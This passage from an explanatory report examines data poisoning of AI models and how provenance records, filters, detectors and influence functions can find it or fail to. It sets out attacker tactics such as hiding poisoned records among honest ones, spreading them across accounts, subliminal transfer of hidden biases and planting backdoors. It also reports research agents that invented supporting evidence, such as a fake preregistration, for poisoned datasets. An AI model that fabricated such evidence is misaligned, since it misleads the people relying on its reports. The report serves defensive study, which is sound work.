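Suppose three accounts have 100 records each and discrepancies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6. With *λ* = 1, equal weights give 0.233 + 0.058 = 0.291. Ignoring the third account gives 0.050 + 0.071 = 0.121, which is much better. Equal weights would be better only if *λ* were above about 14.

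Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on pictures of animals divided among 59 sources, plus a trusted set of 500 pictures. For each of 85 classification tasks, they corrupted some of the sources in six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. Even with 55 of the 59 sources corrupted, the method clearly beat training on the trusted set alone in 325 of the 510 combinations of task and corruption, and it did about as well in the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* objects that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone, but these results partly answer the objection by showing that a small trusted set can be more useful for judging other data.

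An attacker can keep the discrepancy low by mixing poisoned records with honest ones. Suppose account 417 contains 250 poisoned records and 1,750 honest ones that resemble the trusted set. The poisoned records are an eighth of the account, so even a classifier that misclassified all of them and no honest ones would have an error rate of only 12.5%. Apart from sampling error, the discrepancy cannot exceed 0.125, which might be no higher than for an honest laboratory with unusual samples.

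Several other methods limit how much any one source can influence a model:

- **Comparing sources with one another.** *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) describes a way to filter out sources that disagree with the rest. *FLEA* (2021) applies a similar approach to training models that are also fair to different groups of people. Neither needs a trusted set, but an attacker with enough fake accounts could make the honest sources look like the outliers.
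- **Combining sources robustly.** In ordinary training, a source with more records has more influence. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) suggests computing each source's proposed adjustment to the model separately and combining the adjustments with something like a median. An attacker then gains little by adding records to one account, and has to acquire more accounts. More accounts would help the attacker a great deal, however. The paper's analysis of simple models suggests that 50 poisoning accounts could overcome about 2,500 times as many records from each honest account as a single poisoning account could.
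- **Splitting and voting.** A developer can divide the corpus into parts, train a separate classifier on each, and let them vote.

Splitting the data by source makes voting much more resistant to poisoning. If a developer divided the invented corpus at random into 101 parts, 250 poisoned records would reach about 93 of them, although most would receive only two or three. If each account's records stayed together, all 250 would be in one part and could change only one vote. But each classifier would learn from only about 1% of the data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that such methods can involve training thousands of models and consulting all of them for each prediction.

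A language model can also learn to treat sources differently if its training data carries source labels. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements with one of two random tags. Only statements with the first, reliable tag agreed with the rest of the data. In later training, the model absorbed new statements more readily if they had the reliable tag. The effect was small, and in one test the model absorbed statements with a new tag better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. A developer would want the model to absorb less from new sources than from reliable ones, since an attacker can easily get a new account.

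*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that labelling web documents with their domain made pre-training more efficient, perhaps because the model learned which sources were useful. Topic labels generated by another model worked about as well, so the benefit may not depend on knowing a document's origin. The experiments tested efficiency, not poisoning.

Source-based filtering is still far from standard practice. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists combining it with provenance as a direction for future work. The survey names two obstacles: deciding which sources are reliable and finding enough good data among them.

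### What counts as one source?

All of these methods depend on the developer choosing groups that match how the attacker works. In the hypothetical corpus, an attack that needs 1% of the data takes 100,000 records, or 50 average accounts. If the developer leaves out one of these accounts, the other 49 still supply 98,000 poisoned records that teach the model the same thing. The models trained with and without that account perform about equally well, so the account passes, as does each of the other 49 when tested the same way.

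To see the effect, the developer has to leave out all 50 accounts together, which requires other provenance that connects them, such as the date of registration. If people opened the 5,000 accounts evenly over ten years, about ten would date from any given week, so a week with 60 would stand out. An attacker could avoid this by opening one account a week for a year. The developer might then look for a shared institution, email domain, sequencing machine or submission program. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* describes a 2008 defence that used the time each example entered the training set.

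An attack that needs only 250 records, an eighth of the number in an average account, can fit in a single account and leave no pattern across accounts. The basic leave-one-out test would also miss it, because an average account makes up only 0.02% of the corpus and removing one would change accuracy by less than the normal variation between training runs.

Baracaldo and colleagues suggest a way around this for networks with many sources. The developer picks 10 to 20 other sources at random, trains small models on them with and without the suspect source, and repeats this several times. In the invented corpus, a small model that included the suspect account would be trained on 22,000 to 42,000 records. The 250 poisoned records would make up between 0.6% and 1.1% of that data, compared with 0.0025% of the full corpus. This might reveal poison that lowers accuracy, as long as the account contains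 little else. In the IBM experiments, each compromised device sent only poisoned data. An account that also contains 1,750 good records may improve the model overall, so a test of the whole account would favour keeping it.

Real sources also vary greatly in size. In one large collection of web text used by *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, the top 0.2% of web sources supply 41.6% of the documents. Removing one of the largest sources would probably harm a model whether or not that source contained poison, so the developer would have to divide the source further.

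The name on a source may not identify the author either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who insert text into other people's web pages. Grouping this text by website would mix the attacker's words with the site owner's. Scientific repositories have a similar problem when one institutional account submits data for many laboratories, because the account record is little help in identifying who produced a particular sequence.

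Honest sources can look suspicious because they are unusual. If only one laboratory sequences a rare family of fungi, its data will resemble nothing else in the corpus, and removing it might raise accuracy on a trusted set that contains no such fungi. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) examines this problem in classifiers, where methods that improve performance on under-represented groups cannot reliably distinguish those groups from poison, and so can give poisoned examples more influence. A trusted set for a genomic model would therefore have to cover rare organisms as well as common ones, although the rare ones are the hardest for curators to check.

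### Why accuracy tests miss dormant backdoors

Developers of large language models already run a version of the leave-one-out test to decide which data is worth using. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training and finished training it with a short run of 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the dataset under test. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes similar short runs for an open model, each compared with a run on 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The developers then tested promising datasets in combination, because a dataset's effect can change when it is mixed with others.

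*Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) makes the comparison more precise. It defines a source's usefulness as the difference in score between two models trained identically, except that one run gives the source extra weight. It repeats this for runs of different lengths to estimate how the benefit grows with more data. With these methods, developers can test individual sources without training a full-sized model each time. But the methods measure quality, so they can miss a source that improves a model's test scores while also planting a backdoor.

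An ordinary accuracy test almost never activates a backdoor. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100,000 clean records, and the attacker's trigger happens to occur in ten of them. If the backdoor makes the model wrong on all ten, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. Removing the poisoned account's data would raise accuracy by the same amount, which is too little to notice.

Experiments confirm that a model can have a working backdoor and still be highly accurate. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained image classifiers on data containing four kinds of backdoor. The classifiers were right on about 95% of ordinary images, and the trigger worked on 90% to 94% of the images that contained it.

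Searching the data for the planted behaviour may not help either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They altered less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the models did no worse on standard benchmarks. They wanted to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data, but an attacker could use the same technique.

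A leave-one-out test could in principle measure something other than accuracy. A developer might compare how the two models respond to thousands of known DNA motifs and investigate any that produce sharply different responses. This might catch a trigger such as the protein binding site in the DNA experiments. It would miss an artificial trigger that was not on the list, and the small models used for testing might not have learned the backdoor.

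### Starting from a few confirmed cases

SAGE looks for poisoned data without using records of origin. It assumes that experts have already examined a few training examples and confirmed that some are poisoned and others are clean. It then compares every remaining example with these and removes those that look more like the poisoned ones than the clean ones. The comparison uses a separate model, trained on other images to place similar ones close together.

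Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. In their main experiments, 500 of the pictures carried subtle changes intended to make the classifier mislabel one chosen picture. The experts' set contained only two poisoned pictures and 20 clean ones, two from each category. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence.

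SAGE was less effective against the backdoors, whose success rates fell to between 13% and 46%. On a second collection of pictures, it found only about half of the poison. SAGE also needs confirmed examples of poison to start from, and Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of such subtly poisoned pictures. They warn that an attacker could make the poisoned examples less alike. They also warn that the method might not work on data unlike ordinary photographs, and they did not test it on sequences or molecules.

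Combining a detector like this with provenance could make both more useful. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, SAGE wrongly removed about 0.5% to 1% of the clean pictures. Suppose a similar detector for the invented corpus found 96% of poisoned records and wrongly flagged 0.75% of clean ones. If account 417 held the only 250 poisoned records, the detector would flag 240 of them, but they would be hard to find among the roughly 75,000 clean records it also flagged from across the corpus.

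Counting the flags by account makes the problem much easier. An honest account would have about 15 flagged records, and account 417 would have about 253. These figures assume that false alarms are spread evenly, but many might come from the laboratory with the rare fungi. A curator could still review a few dozen accounts with unusually high counts. The attacker's best response would be to spread the 250 records over 50 accounts, so that each had about 20 flagged records, which is close enough to 15 to pass as chance.

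Provenance could also help experts find the first confirmed cases. They could begin with new accounts, groups of related accounts and records with gaps in their history, rather than inspecting records at random. *SAGE* warns that the clean examples need to cover every category. When the researchers chose them at random, the program wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures, compared with about 200 when every category was represented.

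### Poisoned datasets found by research agents

AI agents that search for and analyse datasets create another chance to catch poisoned data before use. Here the attack occurs at retrieval rather than in training, so the poisoned data can change the conclusion of the agent's study without changing the model's parameters.

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested three widely used agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). They chose five topics, including hiring discrimination, fertility and immigration in Europe, and the safety of self-driving cars. For each topic, one researcher altered a real public dataset to support a false conclusion and added a misleading description. Another researcher independently wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset. To avoid spreading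 false data, the team kept the poisoned copies in private repositories and made them appear in the agents' search results as if they were public.

The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In 49.56% of runs, the final report contained the poisoned findings without a caveat. The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to poor methods rather than manipulation. The results did not differ significantly between poisoned data that contradicted the original finding and data that exaggerated it.

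More demanding requests reduced the damage, but mainly because they led the agents to different data. When the request called for a critical analysis, 27% of runs ended in a poisoned conclusion, compared with 61% for a one-sentence request. The agents were no better at recognising poisoned data. Some invented evidence in its favour. One claimed that the researchers behind the poisoned dataset had registered their study plan in advance, and another that a peer-reviewed paper cited the dataset. Others accepted the poisoned copy's criticisms of the genuine dataset.

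Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences in a second set of 450 runs. Telling the agents to behave like careful, sceptical scientists reduced complete successes to 16.67% and raised detection to 30.67%. The stronger defence added an audit with five checks:

- whether credible publications use the dataset
- whether it has signs of a good reputation, such as downloads and citations
- whether its values contain statistical anomalies
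- whether it agrees with other datasets on the topic
- whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose

The attacker did not fully succeed in any of the 150 audited runs, and the agents flagged the poisoned data in 77.33% of them. The agents still used the data in 40% of runs. In most of these, they either identified the manipulation or kept the false results out of their reports, but in 8.67% of all audited runs some poisoned results remained, with a caveat or a partial warning. In three cases, the audit also resulted in a recommendation not to use a genuine dataset, because the data had real anomalies.

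The three agents often disagreed about which datasets were poisoned. Counting a dataset as suspect if any of them flagged it would have raised detection under the audit by almost 19 percentage points, to 96%. A laboratory could therefore detect more poisoned data by having more than one agent check the same datasets.

Conflict with other datasets was the strongest predictor of a high risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. Publications and reputation were much weaker predictors. Because the agents based each rating on the same five checks, this comparison shows which checks most influenced their ratings, not necessarily which were most accurate. The ranking still makes sense, since reputation is easy to fake. For example, three of the four hosting platforms counted downloads by a dataset's own uploader.

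The results may not carry over directly to the natural sciences, because all five topics were social questions and all the datasets were tables. An agent may have firmer expectations about a well-studied protein than about hiring trends, which would make false data easier to notice. But a specialised field may have few other datasets to compare, and fewer people who can recognise an implausible value.

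Although Gyevnár and colleagues call their defence a provenance audit, none of its checks verifies the data's lineage. A lineage check could have caught several of the poisoned copies. For example, the original data on traffic stops in Philadelphia ends in mid-2018, but the poisoned version continues to the end of 2024. An agent that compared the poisoned version with the publisher's release would have found six years of records with no known source. In the fertility dataset, the researchers changed existing values, which would no longer have matched the original. The self-driving car data also included invented mileage figures that had no original to compare against. To check those, an agent would need a signed statement from whoever collected the data, and a reason to trust the signer.

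## Does provenance help when poisoned data looks clean?

An agent can spot changed values by comparing a doctored dataset with the original, but some poisoned data has no changed values. Each record is a sensible reply to a sensible request, with no false label or visible trigger, yet a model trained on thousands of them learns a behaviour its developer didn't intend. In the best-studied cases, another AI model wrote the data, so a developer who can't find the problem by reading the records might still avoid it by knowing which model wrote them.

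### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, called the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, called the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

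No single list of numbers reveals the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that part of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo, where the signal probably depends more on the order of the numbers. To notice a shift in frequencies, an inspector would have to know which model the teacher was and compare the whole collection with that model's ordinary output.

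Clean-looking data can transmit more than a preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a teacher model to predict the output of an arbitrary numerical function, a task that resembles a scientific model's work. They had the teacher write word lists and answers to everyday instructions, then removed every digit and every word connected with the task. A student model trained on the filtered text explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to real examples.

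This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A student that saw only the finished text learned the format of the answers and nothing about the function. Most downloadable datasets contain only finished text, which limits the danger. But text alone was enough to raise a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%. When the student learned from probabilities, the researchers also passed on part of a backdoor through lists of numbers. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts that contained a woman's name and on none that contained a man's name.

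The effect also extends to pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) took student models that handle both words and pictures and trained them only on numbers. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favourite subject.

How much a student picks up from its teacher depends heavily on how its developer trains it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on. They trained students on about 26,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned one only 3%. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. This contradicts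 *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which argued that the whole effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. A dataset that is harmless in one laboratory's training run can therefore be harmful in another's, so a trial run with one method does not show that the dataset is safe with others.

### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed only when teacher and student came from the same base model, the pre-trained model that developers adapt into more specialised versions. It did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, later tested preferences for three animals between OLMo and Qwen, in both directions, and also found no transfer.

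If this condition always held, a provenance record would offer a nearly complete defence. A developer could look up which model generated each sample and reject data from any model that shares a base with the one being trained. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on defending AI systems against tampering, recommends recording the generating model for every synthetic sample and gives the shared base as the reason.

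Tang and colleagues have since shown that the condition is not strict. They compared each student with control students taught by an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain in that group was 61 points. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Most of these models were very small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general ability.

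Excluding related models removes most of the risk from ordinary text, but it helps less when a student learns from a teacher's probabilities. In one common method, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Tang and colleagues found that teachers sharing the student's base had no consistent advantage under this method, and the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A lineage record that named only the author of the text would list the student and miss the teacher.

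### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to work across model families. The poisoned data consists of short, ordinary answers to everyday instructions, and it gives the student model a hidden bias in favor of a chosen subject. The attack worked for nearly all combinations of two teachers (Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1), four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) and four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2). The main exception was GPT-4.1 as the teacher with Stalin as the subject. In a smaller test, data from Gemma 3 also affected Llama, Qwen and a newer Gemma, at rates between 6% and 96%.

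The researchers tried 11 defences that inspect or alter the data before training. Some gave the defender unrealistic advantages. In one, a language model judge received a full description of the attack, including its subject. It flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about the same as its false alarm rate on clean data. Similar judges had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. In another defence, a different model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the attacker's subject as its favourite after training on data from Gemma 3. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

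| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random tenth of the data (a control) | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Remove whatever the informed judge flags | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Rewrite every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only the Stalin attack when GPT-4.1 Mini was the student.

The data may not be as clean as it looks. In the forum post *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) doubts that the filters removed everything, since they might miss indirect associations such as London with rain. Feng and colleagues report follow-up work in which people and language models could often find traces of the hidden preference by reading the data. But a commenter on *Subliminal learning across models*, a post about an earlier version of the attack, gave Claude three of the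 datasets and told it they might be poisoned, and Claude identified the hidden preference in only one. Faint traces of meaning would explain why the attack works across model families, because different models learn many of the same associations from human writing.

The rule about shared base models therefore gives no protection against Phantom Transfer. Recording which model generated each record might help, because the attack needs a large share of the data. In tests on Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. To reach 40% of the invented corpus, an attacker would have to supply 4 million records, which no single account could do unnoticed. But 2,000 honest laboratories could supply them if they all used the same compromised model. Grouping the records by account would not reveal this, but grouping them by generating model would show that one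 model had written 40% of the corpus.

### How much can a very good filter do?

The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne use that result to argue that even excellent filters fall short. In their calculation, 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as many for 250 to get through, or about 287 million tokens. A model with 5 trillion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter would be trained on 100 trillion tokens, and the attacker's material would make up 0.00029% of them. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker would need only 0.000029%.

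The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on several assumptions. The biggest is that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than the largest one Souly and colleagues tested, which had 13 billion parameters. If that assumption is wrong, the answer could change by orders of magnitude in either direction. Banerjee and Aarne also assume shorter documents than Souly and colleagues used. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens in total, which raises the final share to 0.00042%, a difference that hardly matters.

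The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the filter. An attacker who can test documents against a similar filter would submit only those that pass, and might again need just 250. Phantom Transfer shows how much worse a filter can perform on material it was not built for. The judge in that study had a best detection rate of 5.8%. If it were the only defense against a 250-document attack, the attacker would need to submit about 265 documents.

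Banerjee and Aarne point out that they assume no false alarms. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of clean text would discard a trillion tokens.

Their calculation leaves out provenance, which helps the defender considerably. To get 250 documents past the filter, the attacker has to submit 250,000, enough to fill 125 average accounts in the invented corpus. If the defender counted rejections by account, as with a detector's flags, those accounts would stand out unless the attacker mixed the poisoned documents thinly with honest ones. If one record in ten were poisoned, the attacker would need 1,250 accounts.

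### What to record about computed data

Scientific models often learn from data generated by other models or simulations. Google DeepMind trained a first version of AlphaFold 2, its protein structure predictor, on experimental structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and then trained the final version on both. Several AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physical simulation fills the gaps between observations. Almost all the experiments on subliminal learning used language models, so nobody yet knows how strongly hidden traits would pass between structure predictors. But a compromised predictor could also poison the data without subliminal learning, by producing coordinates that are slightly wrong but within the normal range of error.

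A useful lineage record for such data has to include more than the name of the model that produced it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that both the prompts and the generating model affect which traits a student acquires. The record also needs to cover how examples were selected. Feng and colleagues describe a technique in which a biased model only chooses examples from an existing dataset, and the student still acquires the bias. A record that traced those examples only to their honest authors would omit the model that introduced the bias.

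Suppose account 417 deposits 2,000 predicted protein structures. The record could hold the following:

| What to record | Example | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | Predicted, simulated or measured | Test the new model only on measured structures |
| Generating model | Name, version and hash of its parameters | Find all the data from a model that turns out to be compromised |
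| The generator's own history | Its base model and training data | Exclude relatives of the new model, or of a compromised one |
| Inputs | Accession number and version of each protein sequence, and any prompt | Check whether someone chose unusual inputs |
| Settings | Software version and random seed | Rerun a sample and compare the results |
| Selection | 5,000 structures generated, 2,000 kept, and the model or rule that chose them | Look for bias in what was left out |

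For a simulation, the record would list the code version, the starting conditions and any input observations instead of the model's parameters. If part of the simulation is a trained model, as is increasingly common, that part needs its own entry.

A sceptic can rerun the computation, just as they could rerun a recorded filtering step. If account 417 altered the structures after generating them, or named the wrong model, rerunning 50 of them would probably reveal it, provided the changes were widespread. Results can differ slightly between computers, so the comparison needs some tolerance, and an attacker could hide small changes within it. A rerun does not help if the generating model is itself compromised, because it will produce the same poisoned structures.

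### Which sources can a developer exclude?

With an accurate provenance record, a developer can exclude data generated by models related to the one being trained, data from generators with known faults, and data with no recorded generator. The developer can also limit the share of data that comes from any one generator.

Conmy's experiments show why knowing about a fault in the generator can be more useful than searching the data for it. A Qwen model used as a teacher often denied documented facts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Conmy trained a Llama model on its answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the only four answers that a classifier found to touch on those subjects. The Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions on the sensitive subjects, with honest answers from a different model, reduced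 this to about 5%. The 20,000 answers alone would have given no reason to add those questions, but someone who knew that Qwen had written them could have looked up its weaknesses before training.

This works only for faults that somebody has already found. Suppose an attacker, or an insider at the company that develops a popular structure predictor, has planted a bias in it. Account 417 uses the predictor in good faith and records its name, version and hash correctly. Every signature is valid, and a developer who checks the record has a reason to trust the data more, because it came from a respected model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that compromised models could pass hidden loyalties to their successors in this way.

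Defenders have to examine the models themselves to detect the poisoning. Draganov and colleagues questioned students directly about their preferences, and a judge flagged a problem in every test of a pro-Reagan model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The method worked much less well on models with a backdoor. Amjith and colleagues could identify the hidden trait of nearly every student from the changes in its parameters, but their method requires access to the model before and after training.

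Another approach is to obtain data for the same task from several generators and look for disagreement. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes one such method, which keeps a hidden trait out of a model's answers as long as only a minority of the datasets carry it. For protein structures, a developer could compare three predictors and set aside the proteins on which one differs from the other two. The comparison means little if two of the predictors learned from the third one's output, and a developer can rule that out only if the provenance record includes each predictor's training data.

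## Can provenance trace poisoning, undo it and deter it?

Some poisoned data will pass every check, and the first sign of it will be abnormal output from the trained model. Suppose a developer has trained a DNA model on the invented corpus, and a laboratory reports that whenever a prompt contains a certain short motif, the model continues it with the same 60-letter sequence. The developer doesn't yet know that the cause is 250 poisoned records in account 417.

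The developer cannot identify account 417 from provenance alone. Lineage shows which data went into a model, and this model derives from the records of all 5,000 accounts, so a backward query from the model returns every account. To narrow them down, the developer needs data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. Once attribution has picked out some suspicious records, the developer can use backward queries to find where they came from and forward queries to find what else they affected.

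### Searching for the model's output

The quickest way to find suspect documents is to search the training data for the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. It compares a response with 4.6 trillion tokens of training text and shows documents that contain the same passages word for word. Tracing an average response takes about four and a half seconds.

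The search is fast because the software sorts every position in the training text in advance, by the tokens that follow it. All the occurrences of a phrase are then next to one another in the sorted list, and a search that halves the list at each step can find them among 4.6 trillion positions in about 42 steps.

The DNA backdoors reproduced the planted sequence exactly, so a search like this might well find the poisoned records at once, provided the sequence is long enough to be distinctive. If DNA letters were random, a given 20-letter sequence would appear by chance about eight times in a corpus the size of Evo 2's, and a 25-letter one would have less than a 1% chance of appearing at all. But real DNA is far from random, and even a 60-letter stretch of a common gene may appear in thousands of unpoisoned genomes.

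An attacker can also vary the copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method, because each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share. Such variation is less of an obstacle for DNA, since biologists already use alignment tools, such as BLAST, that tolerate small differences.

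Searching the training data for matches doesn't help when the model's output contains nothing distinctive to search for. If account 417 had taught the model to rate certain harmful mutations as harmless, the suspicious output would be just a number. Even when a search finds a match, that doesn't prove the matching data caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume it did.

### Estimating influence

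The most direct way to test whether suspect records caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without them and see whether the behaviour disappears. This takes a lot of compute even for research models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining.

Most attribution methods therefore estimate the effect from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, that gives the direction to change the parameters to make some output more likely. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, and the planted sequence becomes more likely if they move in the direction (2, −1). Training on record A moves them in the direction (1.8, −0.9), and training on record B moves them in the direction (0.3, 0.7). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a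 score of 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5 for A and 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 for B, which means that training on A makes the planted sequence more likely, while training on B barely changes its likelihood.

Influence functions, which come from statistics, refine this score:

influence = *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*r*

Here *g* is the gradient for the behaviour, *r* is the gradient for the training record, and *H* is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises with each change to the parameters. With billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to compute exactly, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

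Recent methods are fast enough for a large fine-tuning set. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) computed compressed gradients for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, leaving out *H* and using only the last four blocks of the network's layers. At that rate, the 10 million records of the invented corpus would take about 11 hours if they were similar in length to those examples. But Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for the trillions of tokens in pre-training data.

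Fast rankings can still be inaccurate. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They tested whether the gradients of the harmful answers were more similar to those of the insecure examples than to those of similar but secure examples. The AUROC was 0.604 for one model, only a little better than guessing, and 0.865 for the other. Even at 0.865, a poisoned record in the invented corpus would on average rank behind about 1.35 million clean ones.

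### Why influence scores can miss poison

Backdoors are hard to trace with influence scores because many records teach the model the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document taught a fact, TRAK, a widely used method, ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught it, fewer than 10% of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. On the same two tests, EK-FAC, a closer approximation of influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%.

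The researchers traced much of the problem to the way these methods measure training error. The usual measure multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the trained model gives to that token. If that probability is 99%, the gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size. A reliable backdoor makes the model give the planted tokens a very high probability, so the usual measure would give less weight to the strongest evidence in a poisoned record. The methods then average over the whole document, which dilutes the evidence further.

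Yu and colleagues changed the measure to remove this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many decoys, these changes raised the share of correct documents that a simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%. Keyword search also did well throughout, because each fact contained distinctive names. A developer who knows the trigger should therefore search for it before trying more elaborate methods.

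How well tracing works also depends on how the misbehaviour is described. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on science questions. The trigger produced a wrong answer only in certain contexts, and the attack worked 80.9% of the time. TracIn, a method that combines gradients from several points in training, was best at finding the poison. Of the examples it ranked in the top 5%, 57% were poisoned when the researchers traced influences on the whole response, and 95% when they traced influences on the wrong answer alone. Three other methods reached 26% to 32% when tracing the wrong answer alone, compared with 11% for random choice. Removing the top tenth of TracIn's ranking reduced the attack's success to about 5%.

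The experiment also included honest examples that happened to contain the trigger. A method that compared the model's internal representations flagged 21% of these, about twice as many as expected by chance, while TracIn with the narrower question flagged 0.1%. If a trigger is a natural binding site, as in one of the DNA attacks, flagging honest examples would cast suspicion on laboratories whose samples really contain that site.

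Representations can work much better when combined with gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), from the same group, combines the model's internal representation of a prompt with a gradient showing how that representation would have to change to produce the response. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, almost all of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. The best gradient-based alternative put only about two poisoned examples in its top ten. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces malicious code suggestions without gradients, using a fingerprint of their meaning and structure.

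Researchers have also applied influence functions to scientific models, though to explain predictions rather than to find poison. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025), in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, studied protein models across hundreds of laboratory mutation experiments. They report in their abstract that a protein's evolutionary relatives in the training data contribute most to the likelihood the model assigns it. According to *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), the influence follows a power law, with a few sequences accounting for much of it. An investigator who used influence functions to find out why a model favoured a strange protein would therefore get a list of the protein's relatives, most of them probably legitimate, and would need their provenance to see whether an unusual number came from one account.

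Influence functions also cannot separate the effects of pre-training from those of fine-tuning, because they work from the finished model, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. Lineage can fill this gap by showing which stage used each record.

### Tracing poison in image classifiers

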